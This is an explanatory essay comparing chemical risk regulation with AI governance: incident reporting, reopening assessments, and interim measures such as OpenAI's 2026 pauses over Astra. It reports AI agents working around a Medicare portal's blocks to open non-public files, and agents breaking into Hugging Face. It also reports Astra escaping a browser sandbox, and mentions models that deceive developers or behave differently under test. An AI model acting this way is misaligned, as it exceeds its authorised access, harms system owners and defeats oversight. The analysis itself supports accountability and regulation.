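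The Los Angeles Times article *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* puts the maximum fine for the whole case at $313 million and a year of Teflon profits at about $200 million. On those figures, the fine was about 3 per cent of the maximum, or 19 days of profit. A company that considered only the fine would have done better to keep quiet. But private lawsuits cost much more. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which it had spun off to run the plant, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 claims.

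After the evidence came out, the threshold above which DuPont had to supply clean water or treatment to people near the plant fell more than 2,000-fold. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* lists it as 150 parts per billion in drinking water in 2002, 0.5 in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017. Much of this drop came from later research and cannot be blamed on the missing data. However, DuPont was already using its own guideline of 1 part per billion in the 1980s, which was 150 times stricter than the level officials chose in 2002.

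### Incident reports for AI models

Chemical companies mostly have to report what they know, such as a laboratory result, whereas the AI deadlines in the table apply only to incidents. None of those deadlines applies if a developer's own tests show that a released model is more dangerous than the developer stated in its Model Report. The European Commission's Code of Practice requires the developer to update the report, but only within "a reasonable amount of time". The developer must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

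The Code's rules on incidents are more specific. A developer must report an incident once it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm, without waiting to be certain. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, what part the model played and what the developer has done so far, though the developer can mark some details as not yet known. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

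California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about a tenth of what DuPont paid. It also accepts incident reports from members of the public, who have less reason than developers to withhold them.

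Before these rules, reporting was largely up to the companies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published reports on how people misused their models, but they chose which cases to include. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, but the institute could not tell how they were using the agreement.

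### The OpenAI agent in Medicare's files

In an internal OpenAI test in June 2026, an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, had to find information about public spending on medicines. It tried the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the portal blocked some of its requests. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agent worked around the blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. The portal holds statistics rather than individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

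The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing its agents' activity. It had begun the review partly because some of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI informed the Australian government on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company emailed a public mailbox for disclosures. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, alerted the country's cybersecurity centre on 15 September.

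Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI explained that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". The government may have caused some of the delay, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

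A developer may reasonably want to check the facts before reporting an intrusion, but the Code allows for that by having developers report early and send updates later. If the breach had counted as serious and the Code's five-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have missed the limit even with a discovery date of 31 August, ten days before it sent the email. If it found the intrusion on 1 August, it took 40 days to send the email. However, the Code requires developers to report to European authorities, and does not require them to tell a government elsewhere that a model has entered that government's computers.

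A stricter deadline would not have shortened the delay between June and August, because OpenAI did not yet know. Under all the AI rules in the table, the deadline runs from when the developer finds out, so a developer that rarely checks its logs has fewer deadlines to meet. REACH and TSCA partly avoid this problem by also counting what a company should have known. AI rules could do the same, at least for the actions of a developer's own agents, which the developer can monitor better than anyone else.

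### Searching for evidence

Regulators can also look for evidence themselves. *An approach to identify, prioritise and provide regulatory follow-up actions* (Soeteman-Hernández, Hogendoorn and colleagues, 2018) describes a method developed largely at RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. Staff search scientific journals, news sites, databases and professional networks for signs that a chemical is causing unexpected harm. Experts discard the weak signals. If regulators have already restricted the substance, they can pass the signal to inspectors. Otherwise they collect more information on its effects and people's exposure to it, rank it against other candidates and consider measures such as a workplace limit for those that rank near the top.

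The search for harmful chemicals in workplaces usually starts with an illness. If several cleaners at one firm developed asthma, for example, a doctor might report the cases and experts would look for a chemical that could explain them. In the environment, the search starts with measurements of what is in the water, soil or air. Attributing harm to one substance is much harder there because many others are present and their concentrations keep changing.

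The EU's "one substance, one assessment" rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EUROGIP's *New rules for assessing chemical risks in Europe* (2026). Under these rules, ECHA will run a common platform for data on chemicals, including studies and measurements of chemicals in people's bodies, with an early-warning system for emerging risks. This should make it easier for one agency to find a study that a company gave to another. But the platform may not be working until the end of 2028, and it will not contain studies that companies have kept to themselves.

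Published research is easier to search, but it matters who searches it. A manufacturer applying to renew an EU pesticide approval has to submit the relevant peer-reviewed literature from the previous ten years, so the company makes the first judgement of what is relevant. That is a good argument for the member states' plan to have EFSA monitor the literature itself.

Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must keep monitoring their models after release. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and checking public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Developers must also look for serious incidents in sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. The databases are useful for spotting patterns, but those that rely on press reports miss incidents that journalists have not heard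 about. The Medicare breach, for example, could not have appeared in such a database before late September.

The Code also lists bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws such as a new jailbreak. The payment gives outsiders a reason to look for flaws, while the developer's own staff may not have one. The developer still receives the finding and decides what to do about it, so a regulator may never hear of the flaw.

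The Code deals with this partly through outside evaluators. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide the model's written reasoning, if it is available. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as security and user data, and they normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The exemption for models similarly safe to a reference model also covers this access requirement.

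Employees may know about a problem before any evaluator does. The experts who led the drafting of the Code urged the AI Office to set up a whistleblower channel with the option to report anonymously, and the Commission opened one in November 2025.

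## Deciding whether new evidence reopens the assessment

Most new evidence that assessors receive doesn't change their assessment. A new rat study may repeat an old result, and a jailbreak may work only on requests that would do little harm. Redoing an assessment takes a lot of expert time, so assessors first screen the evidence, checking briefly whether it is strong and relevant enough to justify the work. Stricter screening spares them months of confirming assessments that were right, but makes it more likely that a wrong one stays in force.

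### How strong a signal has to be

A hypothetical agency has 1,000 assessments. Twenty of them (2 per cent) are wrong in a way that matters, but the agency doesn't know which. One kind of signal, such as a published study reporting harm below the guidance value, appears for half of the wrong assessments and 5 per cent of the sound ones, so it is ten times as likely to appear when an assessment is wrong. It therefore appears for 10 of the 20 wrong assessments and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Of these 59 assessments, 10 are wrong, or about 17 per cent.

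Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the odds:

- odds of an error before the signal: 2 to 98
- odds after a signal that is ten times likelier if there is an error: 20 to 98
- probability of an error: 20 ÷ (20 + 98), or about 17 per cent

Even after a fairly strong signal, the assessment is probably right. Whether to reopen it depends on what an error would cost. Suppose a reassessment costs C and always catches an error if there is one, and catching it avoids a loss of L. If the probability of an error is p, reopening pays on average when p × L is greater than C. The avoidable loss therefore has to exceed 50 times the cost of the reassessment before the signal (1 ÷ 0.02), but only about 6 times after it (118 ÷ 20). If a reassessment costs €1 million, the agency should reopen the case for an avoidable loss of €10 million once it has the signal, but not before.

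The result depends heavily on how good the signal is. A weak study that is only twice as likely to appear when the assessment is wrong raises the probability from 2 to about 4 per cent, and the avoidable loss would still have to be about 26 times the cost. A second signal as strong as the first would raise the probability from 17 to 67 per cent, but only if it were independent, and two papers on the same rats count as roughly one signal. The figure of 6 assumes that the reassessment catches every error. If it catches only half, the figure doubles to 12.

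Ten of the agency's wrong assessments never produce a signal. They are among 941 assessments that nobody has questioned, and only a scheduled review is likely to find them.

### EFSA's criteria

No agency knows what share of its assessments are wrong, so assessors need criteria they can apply by judgement. Hardy and colleagues proposed such criteria for EFSA in 2017. EU law requires EFSA to redo some assessments, for example when a company applies to renew its ten-year authorisation for a genetically modified food. In other areas, EFSA updates an assessment on its own initiative or when the Commission, the Parliament or a member state asks it to. The criteria help most with these unscheduled updates.

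EFSA's first task comes before any new evidence has arrived. It should pick out the assessments that are most likely to need updating and actively search for new data on them. Four criteria identify them:

- Gaps in essential data left large uncertainties in the previous assessment.
- New concepts or methods could significantly affect its conclusions.
- The data behind it may be out of date.
- Some group's estimated exposure is close to the guidance value, or there is only a small margin between people's exposure and the doses that cause harm.

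In the imaginary agency, the first three criteria would raise the starting probability of 2 per cent. If large data gaps raised it to 10 per cent, the same signal would then raise it to 53 per cent, and reopening would be worthwhile if the avoidable loss were at least about twice its cost. The fourth criterion concerns how large an error must be to matter. A small correction puts people above the guidance value if they already take in 90 per cent of it, but even a large correction may not if they take in 1 per cent.

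Hardy and colleagues wanted EFSA to say in the original assessment, where possible, that it would need such a search, and to set up a monitoring programme for it. When new data arrive, EFSA should ask three screening questions:

1. Are the data relevant and reliable?
2. Do they address important gaps that the earlier assessment identified?
3. Are they likely to affect its conclusions significantly?

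In the earlier example, a second laboratory finds that the invented substance weakens rats' immune response. The study is relevant if the rats swallowed the same substance that people eat, and it is more reliable if it used enough animals and a proper control group. It fills a gap if the first assessors had noted that nobody had tested the immune system. It would also lower the guidance value to 0.01 mg/kg, half of what people take in, so the answer to the third question is yes. If people took in only 0.0005 mg/kg, the guidance value would fall just as much, but intake would still be only one-twentieth of it.

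The third question is the hardest because answering it properly requires doing much of the reassessment. Screeners have to guess how the evidence would look after a full review. More than once, EFSA examined new studies of bisphenol A and decided not to revise its assessment.

A small working group should screen the new evidence, under the scientific panel or unit that made the original assessment. EFSA's management then decides whether to update the assessment, together with the Commission or other risk managers where the law requires it. It also has to consider the legal position, the consequences for companies and others, and its own resources. The original panel knows the evidence best, but it also has to judge whether its own conclusion still holds. Letting management decide only partly solves this problem, because management has to rely on the panel's account of the science.

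Hardy and colleagues recommend publishing the scientific reasons for an update, the data behind the decision and a timetable. They also recommend a cut-off date for new studies, because each new paper could otherwise delay the result. In 2017, EFSA had not yet adopted a common procedure for applying these recommendations.

### When only the method is new

A new study usually affects one substance, but a new method may affect hundreds of assessments, so Hardy and colleagues set out a separate procedure for methods. Before EFSA adopts a new method, the panels that would use it should estimate how it would affect past assessments and discuss the results with management, risk managers and other stakeholders. The panels should ask whether the method requires new toxicity or exposure studies, which take time to produce, and whether it changes how assessors estimate hazard or exposure. As with new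 data, they should also check whether exposure is close to the guidance value.

EFSA's Scientific Committee preferred the benchmark dose method but did not call for a general re-evaluation of older assessments, particularly where exposure was less than a tenth of the guidance value.

The invented substance shows why this is reasonable. Refitting the original data lowered its guidance value from 0.1 to 0.04 mg/kg. If people take in 0.005 mg/kg, the old value is 20 times their intake and the new one is 8 times, so the practical conclusion is the same. If they take in 0.02 mg/kg, the margin shrinks from 5 times to 2 times, which is worth a closer look. Checking the margin takes little work because the agency already has both numbers. The result can mislead if the exposure estimate is old and people now use the substance in other ways.

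### Pesticide approvals and cancer classifications

Article 21 of the EU pesticide regulation lets the Commission review an approval at any time. The Commission must take into account a member state's request for a review based on new scientific knowledge or monitoring data, but does not have to agree to it. If it sees indications that a substance no longer meets the approval criteria, it informs the member states, EFSA and the manufacturer, and gives the manufacturer a deadline for comments. It can ask EFSA for an opinion, which is due within three months. If the Commission then concludes that the substance fails the criteria, it withdraws or amends the approval.

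The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta challenged EU restrictions on three neonicotinoid insecticides, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that new studies are enough to open a review if they raise concerns about whether a substance still meets the criteria for approval. The Commission does not have to show at that stage that the concerns are well founded, because finding that out is the purpose of the review. This is a sensible rule for screening in general, since regulators would otherwise have to complete a reassessment to justify opening one.

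IARC has far more candidates than it has time to evaluate, so about every five years it convenes an advisory group to sort nominated agents into high, medium and low priority. The group considers whether people are exposed to each agent and how much evidence there is on cancer in humans, cancer in animals and how the agent might cause cancer. If IARC has already classified an agent, the group considers whether new evidence could change the classification. IARC can also add an agent between rounds if important findings appear or a health agency identifies an urgent need.

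Because agents are ranked against each other, evidence that would put one near the top of a short list may leave it waiting on a long one. Even a high priority does not guarantee a date for review. IARC classified PFOA, the chemical at the centre of the DuPont case, as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2014 and moved it to its highest category nine years later. Exposure affects an agent's place in the queue but not how IARC then classifies it.

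### Five grounds in the Code of Practice

For AI models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a single test in Measure 7.6. A developer that has signed the Code must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds. The developer must then repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse the parts that are still appropriate.

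One reason to reopen an assessment is that a condition the developer named in advance has come true. Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, every Model Report must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, if a model completes 40 of 100 test tasks and the threshold is 60, its developer could write that the justification would fail if anyone got the model to complete more than 50 of the tasks, if a jailbreak got past the filters in more than 1% of attempts, or if the company released the weights. A developer can set such limits more impartially before it has customers who depend on the model. But the Code does not require numbers, and a condition such as "if the model proves much more capable than we believe" would be of little use. The AI Office receives the conditions, but the developer can leave them out of any summary it publishes.

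A material change to the model also counts, whether it has happened or is still to come. It may result from further training, new tools or more computation for each answer, and may affect what the model can do or how it tends to behave.

The same goes for a change in use. For example, a developer might build a chatbot's model into software that runs laboratory equipment. This resembles a new use of an old chemical, since the model itself may be unchanged.

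Serious incidents and near misses (situations that could have become serious incidents but did not) are also grounds for reopening an assessment. They may involve the developer's own model or a similar one, including a competitor's. For example, if the police stop a poisoning that someone used one company's model to plan, every other company with a similar model has a reason to check its own assessment.

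Finally, the tests may prove less reliable than they seemed. Researchers might find that models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which would make the results a poor guide to ordinary use. Evaluation methods might also improve materially, or other evidence might suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

Under the Code, a better method can be enough to reopen an assessment. This goes further than EFSA did with the benchmark dose, and with good reason. Chemical assessors have uncertainty factors, and often a wide gap between exposure and the guidance value, to absorb the effect of a new method. Better elicitation nearly always raises the estimate of what a model can do, and a developer may have little margin to absorb the increase. However, elicitation improves constantly, so a developer that reopened its assessment for every improvement would never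 finish it.

Much therefore depends on the word "materially", which the Code does not define. Suppose better prompts raise the invented model's score from 40 tasks to 50. Its margin below the threshold of 60 halves, from 20 tasks to 10. The developer could say that its conclusion stands because the model is still below the threshold, but if it had argued that the risk was acceptable because the margin was 20, that argument has failed. The Code requires Model Reports to give details of safety margins, and a developer that states them precisely will find it harder to dismiss such a result.

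### Models judged by comparison

The Code also lets developers rely on a comparison between models. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, which reduces some of its duties. The European Commission sets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
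- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

Toxicologists do something similar when they use data on one chemical to predict the effects of a closely related one. Comparing models this way saves work on those that add little risk, but developers have to leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty in the comparison.

The weak point is the reference model, which must normally have gone through a full assessment, with a Model Report to the AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference without either, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model can therefore get lighter treatment because it resembles an older one that was never assessed under the Code.

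New evidence about a reference model can also affect every model compared with it. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it had skipped. Six months is a long time if the status was lost because of a newly discovered danger that the models share. The general duty to update a Model Report still applies to the dependent models, so a developer should not wait six months if the justification for those models has failed.

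### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes "off-cycle updates", which analyse single models between the regular Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes one when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, though the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

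A second rule covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic decides that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model already analysed, it has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis. It could therefore use a model for two months before making that decision and still publish on time a month later.

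Both rules concern models that Anthropic has not yet analysed publicly. If someone finds a new jailbreak for a model that Anthropic has already analysed publicly, neither rule requires an update, and the public may have to wait for the next Risk Report. But Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice, so it may still have to update the Model Report that it sends to the AI Office. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic also reviews whether its decisions to use new models internally since the last report still seem reasonable given what it has learned. If it does this candidly, it will find out how often its quick judgements are wrong.

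OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the Code's test of whether a justification has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes what a model can do, uses that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. It does not mention near misses, incidents involving other companies' models or better evaluation methods, though its list is only illustrative.

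OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in two places. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI exempts itself if the capabilities "have not materially changed", so a model with a small gain in ability, or with new tools, could be exempt under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code's. The Code also requires lighter evaluations at set points, while OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them. OpenAI's document is a public summary, and the full framework may be stricter.

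As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under this approach, an ambiguous result is treated as a crossing unless the company has evidence that the model is below the threshold.

New evidence may also reveal a kind of risk that the developer does not test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI reviews this list periodically or when it learns "significant new information". It adds a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A serious risk that nobody yet knows how to measure would not qualify, but OpenAI can put it on a second list for further research.

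### Getting findings back into the risk assessment

A finding can reopen an assessment only if someone passes it to the people responsible for that assessment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for ways of passing findings on in the published safety frameworks of twelve developers. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

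Ten of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less on having a way to update their risk models, which describe how an AI system could lead to harm, with newly discovered risks. Nine scored 10 per cent or less on having a process for finding new kinds of risk after release. No developer scored above 10 per cent on revising its risk models based on the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Ten also paid little or no attention to changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to draw out a model's capabilities.

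Meta scored highest on feeding new risks back, at 75 per cent. It planned to design new tests when experts identified new threat scenarios, and allowed for entirely new areas of risk. But Stelling and colleagues point out that its process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a whole scenario. A model that helped with most of the steps might not trigger the process.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more in practice. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that the study covered. The study also marked down vague promises, such as Google DeepMind's statement that its safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". That is a fair way to judge a public commitment,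 because nobody could show that Google DeepMind had broken this one.

The European Commission's Code partly fills the gap for developers that have signed it. One stated purpose of their monitoring after release is to find out whether a Model Report needs updating.

### Who judges, and how often

Developers apply most of the AI tests to themselves, and their interests differ from the public's. Suppose a company pays for the whole reassessment but would bear only a tenth of the loss from an error. With a 17 per cent chance of an error, reopening is worthwhile for the company only if the total loss would exceed 59 times the cost of reassessment, compared with about 6 times for society as a whole. Even after the signal, the company would be less willing to reopen the case than society should have been before it. Lawsuits, bad publicity and worried staff narrow this gap, while the prospect of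 having to withdraw a profitable model widens it.

It helps if someone else can start the process. An EU member state can ask for a review of a pesticide. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the Commission can then conduct its own evaluation of the model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, but the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can demand an external review.

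Reopening assessments too often also does harm. Of the imaginary agency's 59 reassessments, 49 would only confirm the old result, and the experts working on them would be unavailable for new assessments. In chemical regulation, a low threshold for reopening would help manufacturers use their own favourable studies to challenge strict limits.

A cheap check between the signal and the full reassessment can reduce this waste. Suppose the check costs a twentieth as much as a reassessment, flags 9 of the 10 wrong assessments and clears 40 of the 49 sound ones. The agency then runs 59 checks, which together cost about as much as 3 reassessments, and 18 full reassessments. It finds 9 errors for the cost of about 21 reassessments, or 2.3 per error instead of 5.9. The check misses one error, which may be acceptable for a food colouring with a wide safety margin but not for a model that might help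 someone make a pathogen.

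## Choosing interim measures while the reassessment is under way

Screening can show within weeks that an assessment needs redoing, but the reassessment may take years, and the product is usually on sale throughout. The authority or developer can leave things as they are, restrict some uses, or treat the hazard as present until the evidence rules it out.

If a regulator or AI developer changes nothing during the reassessment and the concern proves justified, people suffer harm for the whole period, and some of that harm may be irreversible. If it treats the hazard as present and the concern proves unfounded, users lose a useful product with no gain in safety and may switch to something worse. A partial restriction takes some benefit away from users even if the product is safe, and still allows some harm if it isn't.

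Take the invented substance again, with a 17 per cent chance that its assessment is wrong and a reassessment that will last 18 months. If the assessment is wrong, the substance does €12 million of damage a month. A ban costs users €3 million a month. A partial restriction costs them €1 million a month and prevents 80 per cent of the damage. The totals over 18 months, in millions of euros, are:

| Interim measure | If the assessment is wrong | If it is sound | Average, at a 17% chance of error |
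|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 216 | 0 | 37 |
| Restrict in part | 61 | 18 | 25 |
| Ban until ruled safe | 54 | 54 | 54 |

The partial restriction has the lowest average loss, and would for any chance of error between about 10 and 83 per cent. But this depends on how well it works. If it prevented only half the damage, it would be hardly better than doing nothing at a 17 per cent chance of error, and a ban would have the lowest average loss once that chance passed a third. A longer reassessment increases all the losses in proportion, so the ranking stays the same, but choosing the wrong measure adds a larger loss.

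The choice of interim measure also affects how soon the evidence arrives, because a manufacturer that can't sell its product has a reason to finish the missing study.

### Emergency powers over chemicals

Article 7 of the EU's general food law lets authorities take provisional measures when an assessment of the available information has identified a possible harm to health but the science remains uncertain. Authorities can use these measures while they wait for the information they need for a fuller assessment. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than the EU's chosen level of protection requires.

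Authorities also have to review the measures within "a reasonable period of time". *General Food Law*, in the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, bases that period on the nature of the risk and the type of scientific information involved. This is sensible because some studies take years, such as a two-year rat study, but it also means that the review has no fixed deadline.

Food emergencies have much tighter deadlines. According to the Food Safety Authority of Ireland's page *Foodstuffs with specific restrictions*, the Commission can take provisional measures, such as suspending imports of a food, after consulting the member states concerned. The EU must then confirm, amend, revoke or extend the measure within 10 working days.

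Under REACH, a member state can take an interim measure before seeking approval. The safeguard clause, reproduced in REACH Online's *Article 129*, requires "justifiable grounds for believing that urgent action is essential" to protect health or the environment, and it applies even if the substance complies with the rest of REACH. The government must immediately inform the Commission, ECHA and the other member states, and submit its scientific evidence. The Commission then has 60 days to authorise the measure for a set period or order the government to revoke it. If the authorised measure restricts sale or use, the government must propose an EU-wide restriction within three months. REACH Online's *Article 52* contains a similar 60-day procedure for serious risks arising from a substance's classification, labelling or packaging.

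France is the only member state that has used the REACH clause, and it has done so only twice, according to the European Commission's *Restrictions*. The three-month deadline may deter governments, because they would have to prepare a full proposal soon after declaring an emergency.

In the United States, EPA can suspend a pesticide while it seeks to cancel the registration. According to EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024), a cancellation hearing would take at least 18 months. To suspend the product during that time, EPA must find an "imminent hazard", meaning that the risks of continued use would probably outweigh the benefits before the hearing ended. A hearing on the suspension itself takes about four months. If even that is too long to wait, EPA can issue an emergency order that takes effect at once.

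American courts have told EPA to weigh how serious, immediate and probable the harm is, how much the public benefits from the pesticide, and how good the evidence is. The calculation above uses much the same factors. A manufacturer can ask for a hearing or go to court, but the order remains in force during the hearing. The order expires after 90 days unless EPA gives notice that it intends to cancel the registration.

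### The weedkiller DCPA

DCPA, sold as Dacthal, is a weedkiller that American farmers used mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. Europe banned it in 2009, as Sierra Club's *EPA Issues Rare Emergency Ban on Weed-Killing Pesticide* points out. EPA had seen signs of thyroid effects in rats by 1999. In 2013 it ordered AMVAC, the only manufacturer, to supply more than 20 studies, including one to compare thyroid effects in adult animals with those in their young before and after birth.

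The studies were due in January 2016. EPA considered several of AMVAC's studies insufficient (EPA, 2024), and AMVAC had still not submitted the thyroid study by April 2022. That month, EPA gave notice that it would suspend the concentrated product from which AMVAC made its weedkillers. AMVAC delivered the thyroid study four months later, more than six years after the deadline.

The study showed that 1 mg/kg per day lowered thyroid hormones in rat fetuses, although ten times that dose did not harm the mothers' thyroids. The highest dose that did not affect the fetuses was 0.1 mg/kg per day. EPA wanted people's exposure to be at least 100 times lower than that, or no more than 0.001 mg/kg per day. It estimated that some workers handling DCPA received up to 2.42 mg/kg per day, more than twice the dose that had affected the fetuses.

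Low thyroid hormone before birth can impair brain development and reduce a child's IQ. The damage may not be obvious at birth, and years later few people would connect it with a pesticide. EPA therefore couldn't rely on reports of illness to show whether the rat study applied to people.

In May 2023, EPA published its assessment of the risks of DCPA to workers and nearby residents, which included evidence that it could harm unborn children. EPA suspended DCPA that August, according to EWG's *EPA emergency order immediately suspends all uses of highly toxic weedkiller DCPA* (2024), but only because AMVAC had not yet submitted other required data. AMVAC supplied enough of the data by November, and EPA lifted the suspension, making DCPA fully legal again six months after the assessment was published.

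EPA and AMVAC spent much of the following period discussing partial restrictions. AMVAC cancelled some products, asked to end use on turf, and proposed buffer zones and limits on how much each worker could handle. In April 2024 AMVAC told EPA that it had suspended sales of its last DCPA weedkiller until EPA approved new labels, and EPA warned the public about the risk.

These measures would not have been enough. Of the 39 ways of handling DCPA that EPA examined, 37 remained a concern even with maximum protective clothing or equipment such as closed cabs. For most work in treated fields, the risk lasted more than 30 days, and spray drift was a concern more than 300 feet away. Growers could also still legally use the stocks they had under the old labels, and EPA had no way to enforce AMVAC's promise to stop selling.

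On 6 August 2024 EPA issued its first emergency suspension of this type in almost 40 years, immediately banning all sale and use. EPA estimated that growers of crops such as kale and bok choy could lose up to 20 per cent of their gross revenue. Growers who sowed broccoli directly in the field could manage with other weedkillers and hand-weeding for about $40 an acre, but those who couldn't find workers might lose over $700. EPA expected almost no effect on shoppers, because these vegetables are traded internationally. AMVAC soon agreed to cancel its remaining products, and EPA completed this on 22 October, 77 days after the emergency order.

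EPA's emergency power worked within a day once used, but EPA didn't use it until two years after receiving the thyroid study and more than eight years after the study was due. For nearly all that time, DCPA stayed on sale by default. If missing the 2016 deadline had led to automatic suspension, AMVAC would have borne the consequences of its own delay. Growers would also have lost the weedkiller before anyone had the decisive study, so such a rule would make most sense when earlier studies had already pointed to the same kind of harm, as they had here.

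### Precautionary classification of AI models

An AI developer can often treat a hazard as present without taking the model off the market. It does this by classifying the model as if it had crossed a capability threshold and applying the safeguards for that level while it continues testing.

*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had decided whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time required these protections when a model reached a threshold, and also when the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The ordinary protections included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting the model weights against opportunistic thieves. The stronger protections were meant to withstand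 sophisticated attackers, though not those working for states.

If Anthropic was wrong to be cautious, it spent money on unnecessary security, and some users may have had harmless biology questions refused. That is a much smaller loss than a ban would cause, so it can be justified at a lower probability of danger. However, the approach requires safeguards that work and a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't add a filter to other people's copies, just as AMVAC couldn't relabel the cans already in growers' sheds.

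Anthropic publishes sabotage risk reports as a different kind of precaution, because it is difficult to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main misalignment risks and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a sabotage risk report on it anyway. It had left Opus 4's classification open and applied the safeguards, whereas for Opus 4.6 it published both a finding and an analysis of what could go wrong, which gave outsiders more to dispute.

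### Astra and the pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Both companies stopped some of their work while they investigated, and OpenAI soon had a second reason for caution. Its unreleased model Astra was approaching the highest cybersecurity level in its policy, "Critical". A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI acted in stages:

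- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announces that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements and monitors every use of the model as an agent.
- **18 August:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run of this kind is still on hold, as is much of the work on Astra.
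- **28 August:** OpenAI restarts the large training run under new security requirements.
- **1 September:** OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announces that the model will be available soon, but that only a small group of testers will initially get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The provisional classification lasted 25 days, during which OpenAI gathered stronger evidence, including a test in which Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. The interim measures allowed work that met the new requirements to continue.

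The training pause had more than one cause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. OpenAI said it paused after the July incident to strengthen its research systems, but told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident specifically.

These measures had significant drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitoring system raises its most serious alert and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defence.

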